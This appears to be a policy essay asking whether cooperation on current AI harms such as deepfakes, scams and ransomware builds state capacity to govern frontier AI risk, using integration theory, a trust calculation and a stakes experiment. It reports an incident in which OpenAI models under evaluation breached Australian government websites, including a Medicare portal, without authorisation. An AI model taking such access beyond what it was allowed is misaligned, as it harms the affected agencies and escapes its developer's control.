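# Does International Cooperation on Present AI Harms Build Capacity to Govern Frontier Risk?

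## The question and what would count as an answer

Many governments cooperate on harms that artificial intelligence (AI) already causes. They trade warnings about cyber attacks, pursue the gangs behind online scams, and write rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. Few cooperate on the danger that the most capable AI models could cause a catastrophe. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the existing cooperation prepares governments for that danger, makes no difference, or gets in the way. Nobody has tested the question directly, so the evidence comes from political theory, laboratory experiments, treaty records and the history of regional organisations in Europe and Southeast Asia.

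A regional computer emergency response team (CERT), such as the one run by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), handles cyber incidents and passes on warnings for several countries. Suppose a group of countries sets one up to deal with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An analyst in one capital spots a new strain and sends the others its technical fingerprint, and they block it. Now suppose an advanced AI model begins attacking networks in several of those countries at once and changes its methods whenever defenders shut it out. The CERT would be of some use, because its members have each other's telephone numbers and a common format for alerts. But it could not order the company running the model to switch it off, and its analysts may never have examined an AI model.

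The nearest large precedent is the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, which did not involve AI. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. It stopped spreading that evening because an independent researcher bought a domain name. According to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Britain then centralised its handling of cyber crises, but very little changed between states, "precisely because no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms". A regional computer emergency response team (CERT) is an attempt to have some mechanisms ready, and the dispute is over how far they would help govern frontier risk.

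### Terms

Present harms are the damage AI already does at scale, such as deepfakes, AI-assisted scams and everyday cyber attacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to the AI Incident Database, a public register that lists over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. This count doesn't show how many people each incident hurt.

Frontier risk is the risk of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, either because people misuse them or because humans lose control of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines "catastrophic" harm as harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and "existential" harm as harm from which humanity never recovers its potential. An AI-driven attack that closed hospitals across a continent would fall well short of either threshold, but it would still count as frontier risk as most policymakers use the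 term.

Spillover means that cooperation on one subject makes cooperation on another more likely or more effective. Lock-in means that mandates, budgets and attention stay on the original subject and crowd out a newer one. The two can happen together. A computer emergency response team might share its contact list with people working on frontier risk, while finance ministries cite the team's budget as a reason not to fund a separate body for frontier risk. Neither may happen, in which case work on present harms does not affect the capacity to govern frontier risk.

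### What capacity consists of

Capacity is what a group of states needs to govern a risk. It has four parts: technical skill, trusted channels, lasting political attention, and bodies with legal powers. Each part may carry over to a new risk, or fail to, independently of the others.

Powers are probably the hardest to extend, since a statute or treaty spells out what a body may do. They also matter a great deal in a crisis. Chatham House finds that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create them from nothing. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments worked through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. A CERT with no authority over AI developers gives governments much less to build on.

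Technical skill can itself give an agency authority. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new when WannaCry struck, but it could lead the response because people trusted its technical judgement. Knowing how ransomware spreads helps somewhat in tracing an attack by an AI model, but it helps little in working out, before release, what a model can do. Even specialist bodies have a wide gap to close in that work. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

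Trusted channels can seem complete and still leave out whoever first learns of an incident. In June 2026, models that OpenAI was training and evaluating got into Australian government websites without authorisation. One was a Medicare data portal, though *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the models did not reach individual medical records. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company discovered the breaches in August and told Australia in September, through a general email address. A hotline between national CERTs would not have shortened that delay, because a private company in another country knew first.

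Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, further divides good channels into advance commitments to notify others, compatible procedures, and standing venues where the parties meet. Older fields have all three. The International Health Regulations oblige states to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to argue over terms during an emergency. AI incidents are harder to categorize. For example, a cyber attack may disable a biological laboratory's safety systems, making it unclear who should handle the incident.

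Political attention is the part of capacity that institutions control least. It rises after one shock and shifts elsewhere when another comes. A computer emergency response team (CERT) that loses it may keep its staff and meetings while ministers stop reading what it sends them.

### Who expects spillover

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, makes a general case for starting small. It argues that states almost never start with a comprehensive regime for a new technology and instead begin with "narrow, practical risk reduction, and the architecture grows from there", as they did in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. For AI, it proposes a short list of agreed extreme risks, a threshold of computing power above which models get extra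 scrutiny, testing before release, and reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours. Neofunctionalism, a theory in political science, holds that such growth happens because integration in one sector creates pressure to integrate others.

The argument supports cooperation on deepfakes less than it first appears to, because all the narrow steps in the GCSP article concern extreme risks from the start. A reader can accept the article's argument and still think that a working group on deepfakes would do nothing to build capacity to govern frontier risk. The same is true of Mengesha's argument that durable regimes often begin locally and widen as trust accumulates, since Mengesha has in mind agreements about frontier models among AI laboratories or between pairs of governments. Mengesha also warns that AI governance must have its arrangements ready before the disasters that usually produce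 them, whereas the older regimes had decades to build trust.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes a step closer. It describes an explicitly hypothetical path to strict controls on AI development, which begins with confidence-building between the United States and China, including a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyber attacks on vital systems such as power grids and hospitals. This shows that people who want the strictest controls can imagine reaching them through cyber security, but it falls short of evidence that states would do so.

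Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) draw on public opinion research in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to argue that mobilising people around everyday AI harms creates "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI risk more broadly. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which message in each set was most likely to move them to act and which was least likely. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. The researchers also report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

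That is decent evidence about what catches people's attention, but it does not show that the attention moves on to frontier risk. A parent who wants chatbots kept away from children may be satisfied with an age limit. The respondents were also members of the public in one country, choosing between sentences, so the result is not evidence about whether governments that cooperate on child safety go on to cooperate on anything else.

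### Who doubts it

The policy writer Anton Leicht rejects the stepping-stone idea in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He expects serious trouble for any negotiation that "starts with deepfakes, copyright or jobs" and only later reaches the misuse of AI and its value as a strategic asset. He argues that negotiations take years, during which governments keep revising their view of how much AI matters. Each revision changes what they want and leads them to reopen whatever their officials had settled.

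Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law on consumer products. Then AI became a matter of economic policy with security implications, and politicians began to see electoral gain in it. Decisions moved up from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust bargains that others had struck for other purposes. The Act almost failed, but it passed and now places special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Supporters of the spillover view can therefore also cite it, as a law designed for lesser risks that was available to be extended. Leicht expects international governance to be narrow and to come out of crises, and wants workable proposals prepared in advance, but acknowledges that temporary treaties have often laid the groundwork for broader institutions.

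Chatham House argues that the interests of the two leading powers are the obstacle to global AI governance. The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to and gains little from a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many other states care more about getting access to the technology than about regulating it. No international body, including the EU and ASEAN, has made substantial progress on global AI governance. If this is right, a better computer emergency response team (CERT) would not address the main problem, which is that states are unwilling to cooperate.

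The deadlock has eased a little since that paper appeared in March 2026. In May, according to the GCSP article, the US Treasury Secretary said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The article doesn't attribute this step to earlier cooperation on scams or deepfakes. The two governments seem to have taken it because both fear terrorists getting these models. If so, it is evidence against the need to cooperate on present harms first.

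Leicht and Chatham House, then, see work on present harms as mostly irrelevant. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, makes the stronger complaint that such work does damage. Policy experts had told the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and some recommended "current issues" instead. Alfour calls this advice wrong, reporting that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and that 112 backed its campaign. Alfour thinks a steady supply of more respectable projects has drawn money and talent away from telling people plainly about the danger.

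In the comments, readers disputed the evidence. One counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, looked up five of them, and found a single speech on superintelligence; the others had said nothing about AI or had spoken about deepfakes and data centres. Alfour also mainly blames technical safety research and cautious think tanks, and puts less of the blame on work on present harms. ControlAI's own history also fits the argument poorly. It ran a short campaign on deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise" and afterwards raised the money for its work on extinction. ControlAI is only one small organisation, but the order of events looks more like spillover than crowding out.

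Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has made a related charge against large technology companies. The institute's newsletter on the 2024 AI summit in Seoul reports that he accused them of steering attention away from existential risk to delay regulation. He also says that governments can deal with ongoing harms and escalating risks together, so he is objecting to the companies' lobbying rather than to work on present harms.

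More people have made the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from the harms of today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns held steady or grew while discussion of existential risk was growing. Attention, at least, does not seem to be a fixed quantity. But budgets are limited, and so is the time of the few officials in a small foreign ministry who understand AI, so lock-in is most plausible for those resources.

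### Three tests

Both sides can find a history to suit them, so a case needs to pass some checks before it counts for either.

1. Did governments actually use the older institution for the new risk? Use leaves traces, such as an alert sent through its channels, staff moved to the new subject or an amended mandate. A communiqué saying that the institution stands ready is not use. The financial crisis passes easily, and WannaCry fails at the international level, where there was nothing to use.

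2. Would the new cooperation have come anyway? In 2008 every major economy faced frozen credit at the same moment, and finance ministers had ample reason to meet with or without a forum. The forum may only have made them quicker. The list of aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance has a further weakness here, because it contains only regimes that grew. Mengesha would judge an arrangement by "whether they measurably improve coordination relative to the status quo", which is the right comparison and a hard one to make. Claims of lock-in face it as well: a government that funds work on scams and none on frontier risk might have funded none in any case.

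3. How large was the jump in stakes? Chatham House thinks the response to WannaCry led to reform because the crisis was limited enough for experts to coordinate informally, without negotiations between political leaders. An agreement on frontier models could require leaders to open their most closely guarded technology to inspection. A CERT that moves from ransomware to phishing has shown that it can take on a similar task under similar conditions, and such a case should move nobody very far on the larger question.

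### Why cyber is a hard case

Cyber attacks are both a present harm and a frontier risk. Criminals already use AI for everyday fraud and intrusion, and the GCSP article puts cyber escalation first among its four extreme risks, ahead of biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It adds that government analysts have already documented hostile states using frontier models to automate attacks. The Australian breaches are an example of both. To the affected agencies they were familiar intrusions, but the intruder was a model acting outside what its developer had authorised. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls them "a new kind of cyber incident".

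This makes it easy to mistake continuity for spillover. If the regional CERT handles ransomware one year and an attack by an AI model the next, it has done the job its members gave it, against a more dangerous threat. That is valuable, but it passes the test of use almost automatically and provides little evidence about whether cooperation can extend from one subject to another. Better evidence would be members using the CERT for something outside network defence, such as agreeing on pre-release tests for models or sharing a warning about a model that helps people make pathogens.

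Starting with cyber security could also lead to lock-in. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary scheme, centred on cyber security, in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. Officials who start there might later use the same access to examine the models for biological dangers. Or they might come to regard frontier AI as a problem for the cyber agencies and leave no one responsible for the other dangers.

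## Theories of why cooperation spreads or stays put

Most theory about how cooperation spreads comes from scholars of European integration. In the 1950s six West European states put their coal and steel industries under a common authority and then built a common market, and these scholars wanted to know whether the first step had led to the second. Later they had to explain why integration stalled. They set out conditions for spillover, in which cooperation in one area leads to cooperation in another. They didn't have technological catastrophe in mind, but we can check whether their conditions hold between deepfakes or cyber attacks and frontier risk.

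### Functionalism

David Mitrany, a political theorist working in Britain, set out the idea in *A Working Peace System* in 1943, before the European Community existed. *International Integration*, a set of encyclopedia articles from the 1960s by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues, describes his doctrine, called functionalism. It starts from the observation that governments divide the world by territory while problems such as disease cross borders. In this theory, states can separate technical activities from political ones and give each technical activity to an international agency designed for that job. An agency that works well becomes a model for others. Agencies with overlapping work begin to coordinate, first in pairs and then in groups, until planning bodies cover broad fields. A general political authority comes last, though Mitrany left that stage vague.

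This is close to the GCSP article's idea of an architecture that grows out of narrow steps, but it gives little support for handing frontier risk to an existing body. If the job determines the agency, a new job needs a new agency, and only the example carries over. A regional CERT would then matter to frontier risk as a design to copy, with features such as its alert format, its duty officer rota and its rules on who may see what. Governments outside the CERT could copy these as easily as its members could.

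Inis Claude, the critic whom Haas and colleagues take most seriously, denied that states can separate technical from political matters. Even if they could, Claude thought, they would put off welfare questions until they had settled their political quarrels, and technical cooperation would grow only until a crisis stopped it. Claude also doubted there was time for such a slow programme. *International functionalism and democracy*, a later defence of functionalism, gives up the claim that technical agencies would be free of political conflict.

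For AI, how well the separation holds depends on the harm. Tracing a phishing campaign is fairly close to a technical job, but testing a model that can find unknown software flaws is not, because intelligence services want those flaws as much as defenders do.

### Functional spillover

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, kept Mitrany's gradualism but little of his faith in neutral experts. *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) put self-interested groups and ambitious officials at the centre of his theory, and Leon Lindberg's 1963 study of the European Economic Community did much the same. Later writers sorted these arguments into functional, political and cultivated spillover. Niemann and Schmitter's *Neofunctionalism* (2009) traces each type back to the original texts.

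Functional spillover happens when states cannot finish one task without taking on another. In Haas's example, a common market in coal and steel would not work well unless transport policy followed, because the ore and coal had to be moved. Lindberg added that the task must be "inherently expansive", meaning tied to other fields from the start. In the encyclopedia article, Haas specified that the task must matter to people's welfare, have specific initial requirements, and be impossible to complete without new powers. He thought uniform road signs did not qualify because they were too trivial for anyone to base further demands on. Joint defence spilled over less readily than common markets, and cultural and human rights programmes had produced little integration.

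Rules on deepfakes do poorly by this standard. Governments can require labels, make platforms remove images and prosecute people who make sexual images of others, all without examining the most capable models. Much of the harm comes from small models that anyone can run on a home computer. One weak link is that governments that ask developers to build hidden marks into generated images start dealing with some of the companies that also build frontier models. But the success of a rule about marking images doesn't depend on what those companies do about biological weapons.

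AI-assisted scams do create pressure to cooperate in other areas. Police who want to stop them soon need banks to freeze transfers, telephone companies to block numbers, and other states to extradite suspects. Functional spillover from scams should therefore lead to agreements on payments and extradition. These agreements would be worth having, but they would not prepare states for frontier risk.

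Among present harms, cyber security has the strongest link to frontier risk. When a model attacks networks in several countries, defenders can block each intrusion, but they cannot end the attacks without knowing which model is responsible and getting its developer to stop it. That creates pressure to require developers to report incidents, and perhaps to require tests of hacking ability before release. The OpenAI breaches in Australia show where this pressure comes from, since the company knew about them weeks before the government did. However, this pressure does not create a reason to test whether a model can help design a pathogen.

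A real link between two policy areas spreads cooperation only if people believe in it. Niemann and Schmitter give the example of the European single market, where governments accepted that abolishing internal border checks required common policies on visas, asylum and police cooperation. The borders had always been porous, so removing the checks changed less than people supposed, but officials repeated the link until it passed for fact and then acted on it. A minister could similarly send deepfakes and loss of control to the same committee just because both are called AI, though they have little in common technically.

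Governments may also decline a first step in cooperation if they expect it to lead to others they dislike. In the talks that led to the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, several governments saw the benefit of letting the Community negotiate trade in services but refused, partly because they expected the Commission to use the new power to regulate services at home. Similarly, a state that hosts frontier developers could turn down even a modest incident-reporting scheme if it expects inspectors to follow. Advocates who promote work on present harms as a step toward strict controls on frontier AI should probably worry about this.

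### Political and cultivated spillover

Political spillover happens when interest groups change their demands. Haas expected companies, trade unions and parties to notice where decisions were now being made, move their lobbying there and form associations across borders. He expected those that gained from the first round of integration to press for more. The European Round Table of Industrialists did roughly this in the 1980s when it campaigned for the single market, because one set of rules was clearly cheaper for its members than twelve. Where the gains were small or hard to see, as in the talks on trade in services, business groups mostly stayed away.

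Banks and telephone companies lose money to scams and could lobby for cross-border enforcement, but they have no obvious reason to also ask for controls on frontier models. Those controls would most benefit the potential victims of a future catastrophe, who have no trade association to lobby for them, though campaign groups such as ControlAI try to represent them. Developers are the organised interest with the most at stake. They might want one international standard in place of dozens of national ones, which would fit Haas's account well, or they might want no binding standard at all. Cooperation on deepfakes would not have created either preference.

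Lindberg cared more about civil servants. Thousands of national officials met in the Community's working groups, and Lindberg thought the habit of solving problems together would change how they saw their own countries' interests. Niemann and Schmitter list what can undermine this: too little time, distrust of an important member, public controversy, hostile ministries at home, and negotiators who lack the expertise for a technical subject. A network of cyber defenders avoids many of these problems. Its members share a trade and often need each other's help the same day. But only the people who take part form the habit. If defence ministries or new AI institutes send different people to the talks on frontier models, the only trust that carries over is what the earlier participants can pass on by recommendation.

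Cultivated spillover occurs when an organisation's own staff widen their mandate by proposing new tasks and brokering compromises. The European Commission is the standard example. It can propose laws, is at the centre of a network of ministries and lobbies, and has helped push integration in telecommunications, energy and air transport. It has the most influence when a powerful member state supports it and when rapid change leaves governments unsure what they want. It had very little influence over trade in services in the Amsterdam treaty negotiations, where it lacked allies and overreached.

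Frontier AI is changing rapidly and governments are unsure about it, which should favour an enterprising secretariat. But most cooperation on present harms has no body comparable to the Commission. A CERT that borrows its analysts from national agencies and has no right to propose rules can suggest a new task at a meeting, but must wait for others to act on it.

Haas tested the general claim on a body that looked unusually promising, the International Labour Organization (ILO), where unions and employers sit alongside governments. In *Beyond the nation state*, their introduction to a reissue of Haas's 1964 book, Ruggie and three colleagues (2008) report that the ILO helped to build up a body of labour law and drew a network of non-state groups around it. It did not rise above the politics of its member governments, because labour, management and states had no common set of goals and could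 agree only on neutral technical services. Cooperation on AI harms that consists mainly of training courses and shared guidelines risks the same outcome.

### Intergovernmentalism, postfunctionalism and Haas's retreat

In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew France from the European Economic Community's meetings, which nearly paralysed the Community for months. In the aftermath, Stanley Hoffmann of Harvard argued in *Obstinate or Obsolete* (1966) that the nation-state was far from finished. He distinguished the "low politics" of trade and welfare from the "high politics" of security and sovereignty, and held that success in low politics would have little or no effect on high politics. Haas replied that the boundary between them was unclear and that Europe would cross it.

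Haas and Hoffmann were each partly right. The European Union eventually adopted a common currency, which is hard to call low politics, but its members kept defence largely in national hands. *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002) lists, among the conditions that favoured Western Europe, that another organisation was handling its external security. Schmitter studied under Haas and is one of the few scholars who still defend the theory, which makes the admission more credible. For most governments, deepfakes and scams are low politics, while control over the most capable models, which their owners regard as a military and economic asset, is high politics by almost any definition. If Hoffmann was right, cooperation on the former will not spread to the latter. Even if Haas was right, cooperation in Europe rarely spread to security, and it took decades when it did.

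Andrew Moravcsik gave intergovernmentalism a fuller account of where state interests come from. In his version, domestic groups and institutions shape what a government wants, and governments then bargain according to their relative power. International officials matter much less than Haas thought. On this view, AI governance would depend mainly on what companies and security agencies in Washington and Beijing want, and a regional body working on scams would matter little. *Explaining European Integration*, an essay published by E-International Relations, objects that Moravcsik leaves out the effect of earlier cooperation on interests, and so excludes spillover from the start. Schmitter adds that if Moravcsik allowed transnational companies and movements to influence governments from inside, the theory would be hard to tell apart from neofunctionalism. The two sides disagree about whether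 cooperation changes what governments want or only records it. Settling this would require comparing a government's position before and after cooperation, because a treaty's text doesn't show whether that position changed.

The early neofunctionalists said little about the public. They assumed a "permissive consensus", in which voters didn't mind integration and left it to elites. In 2009 Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks proposed postfunctionalism, a theory in which that consensus had given way to a "constraining dissensus". Once European questions entered mass politics, voters judged them by national identity as well as economic benefit, and governments lost room to strike deals. Schmitter concedes much of this. He had expected politicisation to help integration, but it came later than he predicted and hindered integration more than it helped.

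AI may differ here, because people angry about chatbots and deepfakes tend to favour regulation. The message-testing survey by Trippenbach and colleagues suggested this for Americans. But a voter can want strict rules on AI companies and still object to foreign inspectors inside them. According to postfunctionalism, public pressure should help national law more than it helps international bodies.

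Haas acknowledged weaknesses in the theory earlier than most of its critics did. The 1958 book treated spillover as more or less automatic and predicted a political community within the twelve-year transition set out in the Treaty of Rome. By the time of the encyclopedia article, Haas called the tendency one "of extreme fragility". Actors who found that a first step had unintended consequences might embrace them or might revise their aims, and Haas saw no reason to think the second response less likely. In 1968 Haas admitted to having neglected forceful leaders and the world outside Europe, and in 1975 pronounced theories of regional integration obsolete for Western Europe. Haas softened that verdict after European integration revived in the 1980s, and in a final essay, published in 2004, judged the revised versions of the theory "no longer obsolescent".

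The surviving theory is conditional. A government can use it to work out what to look for, but it does not justify confidence that work on present harms will spread to frontier risk.

### The other ways cooperation can go

Schmitter (1970) did the most to change spillover from a predicted outcome into one of several possible outcomes. In this revision, cooperation occasionally runs into trouble, and each time the members decide how many subjects to handle together (scope) and how much authority to give the common body (level). Stumpf's university teaching notes, *Handout zu Schmitter*, list seven possible results. The table applies them to the regional CERT after a serious attack by an AI model, and the contents of its third column are invented.

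| Outcome | Scope and level | What the CERT's members might do |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Both rise | Add AI models to its mandate and let it demand reports from developers |
| Spill-around | Scope rises, level stays | Set up a separate AI safety network beside it, with no binding powers |
| Build-up | Level rises, scope stays | Let it order urgent repairs to networks, and nothing else |
| Retrench | Level rises, scope falls | Give it authority over attacks on power grids and drop its work on fraud |
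| Muddle-about | Scope rises, level falls | Put frontier AI on the agenda while paying its advice less attention |
| Spill-back | Both fall | Stop sharing warnings |
| Encapsulation | Little change | Go on trading ransomware alerts |

Muddle-about is the easiest to mistake for success. Stumpf's slides, *The further development of Neofunctionalism*, describe it as letting officials debate a wider range of issues while reducing their power to decide anything. A communiqué that mentions frontier AI for the first time is equally consistent with spillover and muddle-about.

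Schmitter thought encapsulation was by far the most likely result. States that cooperate on a common problem normally end up with a self-contained service organisation that neither takes on new tasks nor changes its members. Hundreds of these organisations exist, perhaps thousands. He called this tendency "natural entropy". Encapsulation differs from lock-in, though, because a self-contained CERT that does its job on a small budget takes nothing away from work on frontier risk.

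The theory is also awkward for people who hope that early successes will lead to bigger things, because Haas and Schmitter think cooperation spreads when it disappoints its members. Contented members leave the arrangement alone, moderately dissatisfied members may try to fix it by adding powers or subjects, and very dissatisfied members are more likely to pull out. A CERT is therefore most likely to expand when it works well enough for its members to value it but has just failed at something important, and they blame the failure on its lack of powers. In Mitrany's theory, by contrast, agencies spread because people admire them. Advocates of the stepping-stone view seldom say which of these processes they have in mind.

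Schmitter concluded from this that if an organisation's role grows without an earlier rise in tension, the growth should not be attributed to functional spillover. To apply this test in a case study, researchers would look for a recorded shortfall that preceded the change in mandate, such as an alert that reached nobody who could act on it.

### Issue linkage

Cooperation can also link two unrelated subjects if governments trade concessions across them. Haas noticed this in the Community, where governments gave way in one field in return for something in another. The Commission brokered these trades, and none of the governments felt bullied.

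In an invented example, state A would gain 5 from a joint operation against scam gangs and lose 2 from a duty to report incidents involving frontier models. State B would lose 1 from the operation, because hosting it is expensive, and gain 4 from the reports. If the two states negotiate the deals separately, B refuses the first and A refuses the second. If they negotiate both together, each state gains 3 overall.

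The more subjects a group of states already cooperates on, the more trades it can make between one subject and another. Among *n* subjects there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four subjects give six pairs and eight give twenty-eight. Niemann and Schmitter cite this count, from Paul Pierson, as a reason integration may speed up as it proceeds. But it counts only possible links, and most pairs offer no trade that anyone wants.

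Hoffmann's objection applies to this kind of trade. *Neo-functionalism explains the integration of the European Union*, on the debating site idebate, quotes him as writing that on vital issues "losses are not compensated by gains on other issues". If A's leaders see their frontier models as the basis of national security, they will refuse to assign the loss from reporting a value such as 2, and no amount of help with scams will make up for it. Linkage therefore looks more promising for modest steps, such as a contact point for incidents, than for access to model weights.

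Timing can also count against starting with present harms. In the example, B offers help against the gangs in exchange for A's reports. If B has already given that help, it has nothing left to offer. B could threaten to withdraw it, but carrying out the threat would damage something that works. Haas saw an advantage in existing agreements, because parties who already agree on some matters look for common ground on others to avoid putting that agreement at risk. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the first agreement comes up for renewal. If members must renew it every few years, B can offer its help again in exchange for the reports.

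### Reusing an institution, and why it may resist

A simpler argument for spillover is that founding an organisation takes a lot of money and work. Governments must negotiate a charter, agree on who pays, find a building, hire staff and give them time to learn to work together. An existing body has already done this. Schmitter notes that giving more authority to a regional organisation is hard while it is new and untried, but becomes more attractive once a competent one exists. Members also find it harder to leave over time, because they have invested more. Several international unions that states created in the nineteenth century outlasted both world wars.

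But they outlasted them largely by staying as they were, and an institution can last for a very long time without leading to cooperation on other subjects. In the encyclopedia, Wolfram Hanreider lists the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, among bodies whose specialised, technical work does not lend itself to spillover into more political subjects.

The cost argument also rests on the easier savings. Reusing an existing institution saves on buildings, recruitment and contact lists, but it may save nothing on the negotiation, which usually takes the most effort, because members have to amend the mandate and each may have a veto. Schmitter observes that European treaty provisions are close to impossible to change for this reason, so they pile up and overlap. This helps explain why Schmitter calls spill-around, the founding of new specialised bodies beside the old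 ones, "particularly attractive and easy". Starting a weak new body often takes less political effort than giving an old one a new power. AI institutes that appear alongside existing cyber agencies may be evidence of this.

An organisation's staff may also keep cooperation from spreading. Haas expected officials to seize new tasks because they wanted more power, while Schmitter expected members to seal an organisation off from its surroundings and let it settle into its own norms. Officials probably either seek or resist a new task depending on what it brings. An analyst who has spent ten years on malware may welcome a larger budget for AI, but resist if that budget must pay for model testing by people with different training. Frontier risk also brings political trouble, so a technical body that governments trust because it stays out of politics has reason to avoid it.

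In later work (1990), Haas asked which organisations do learn to go beyond their first mission. Ruggie lists the traits: an active head, some budget independent of the members, no deep political division among members, professional staff hired on merit, and enough openness to take in outside advice quickly. A good CERT nearly always has the last two, since it hires specialists and talks daily to companies and researchers. It is much less likely to have an independent budget. Members who work together happily against criminals may also be deeply divided over frontier AI, especially if some are aligned with Washington and others with Beijing.

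### How much trust ten successes buy

The last mechanism is trust. The argument is that governments that have worked together on scams will know whom to rely on when the stakes are higher. How much they learn about each other depends on how tempting it was to cheat, which a short calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose a partner is one of two types, reliable or opportunist, and a government begins with no idea which, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. In a low-stakes task, such as passing on warnings about known malware, a reliable partner cooperates with probability 0.95. An opportunist cooperates with probability 0.90, because cheating would gain it almost nothing. After *n* successes in a row, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the partner is reliable:

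0.5 × 0.95ⁿ ÷ (0.5 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.90ⁿ)

After ten successes and no failures, the government's probability that its partner is reliable is about 0.63, only a little above the 0.5 it started with. The increase is small because an opportunist would produce the same record about 35% of the time, compared with 60% for a reliable partner.

If the stakes are moderate, as when the partner is asked to reveal weaknesses in its own networks, a reliable partner still cooperates with probability 0.95, but the probability that an opportunist cooperates drops to 0.60. Ten successes in a row then raise the estimated probability that the partner is reliable to about 0.99, because an opportunist would cooperate all ten times less than 1% of the time. Reaching the same confidence through low-stakes tasks would take about 85 successes in a row.

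Suppose also that a reliable partner would keep a high-stakes agreement, such as one on frontier risk, with probability 0.90, and an opportunist with probability 0.10. With no shared history, the government would put the chance of compliance at 0.50. Ten low-stakes successes would raise that estimate to 0.61, while ten medium-stakes successes would raise it to 0.89, so even repeated low-stakes cooperation is weak evidence that a partner will comply when the stakes are high.

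The model leaves out some factors that would make cooperation less likely to spread and one that could make it more likely. A patient opportunist might behave well at middling stakes in order to cheat later, in which case 0.99 is too high. Governments also change, and as Leicht argued, they keep revising how much AI matters to them, so the partner in the second agreement may not be the type it was in the first. But Lindberg would say that ten rounds of work can change a partner's type as well as reveal it, a possibility the calculation excludes. Experiments in which people play a game at gradually rising stakes give some evidence on whether cooperation can grow in that way.

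Officials who want cooperation on present harms to serve a later purpose can learn more about a partner from some tasks than from others. Sharing malware signatures that are already public carries no risk, so it reveals little about whether a partner can be trusted. Telling a neighbouring government about a breach in one's own tax office is embarrassing and slightly dangerous, and if the neighbour keeps the secret, it has given some evidence that it can be trusted.

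## Experiments on rising stakes and on competing worries

Laboratory experiments can test whether a run of easy successes changes how people behave once more is at stake, which the calculation about trust could not do. Researchers can give some groups an easy start, withhold it from others, and compare how they all behave at the same high stakes. Surveys offer some evidence on lock-in, since they can measure whether people who start worrying about one danger worry less about another.

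### Slow and sudden rises in stakes

In July 2010 a team of economists ran an experiment of this kind at Renmin University of China in Beijing, with 256 people, most of them students. They randomly assigned the participants to groups of four to play a weakest-link game, in which a joint project pays off only if every member contributes. In each of twelve rounds, every player received 20 points, saw the stake for that round, and chose to contribute that amount or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, the contributors lost their stake. At a stake of 14, players ended the round with 34 points if everyone contributed, 6 if they contributed but someone else did not, and 20 if they held back.

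The players could not talk to each other. After each round they learned whether all four had contributed, but not how many had. They did not know what the later stakes would be or when the game would end.

Suppose a player believes there is a probability *p* that the other three will all contribute. Contributing a stake *S* then yields 20 + *S*(2*p* − 1) points on average, and holding back yields 20. Contributing yields more whenever *p* is above one half, whatever the stake. So for a player who cares only about average winnings, a higher stake affects the decision only if it makes the others seem less likely to contribute.

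The researchers compared three paths, with 18 groups on each. All three reached the same high stake for the last six rounds.

| Path | Stake in rounds 1–6 | Stake in rounds 7–12 | Groups succeeding in round 7 | Groups succeeding in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 14 | 14 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Low, then a jump | 2 | 14 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Gradual | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

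In the last round, 11 of the 18 gradual groups succeeded, compared with 6 of those that jumped and 3 of those that began high. (The top stake was 12 in two of the 18 sessions.) Ten more groups began high but were paid more for turning up, to check whether the gradual groups did better only because they had more money by then. In round 7, 30% of these ten groups succeeded.

The evidence that the gradual path did better than the high start is fairly strong. The evidence that it did better than the jump is weaker. When the researchers averaged the last six rounds and counted each group once, a difference that large would have arisen by chance about 6% of the time. Groups that started low and then made a large jump in stakes did not do significantly better than groups that started high. This result should most concern people who hope to move from deepfakes to frontier risk.

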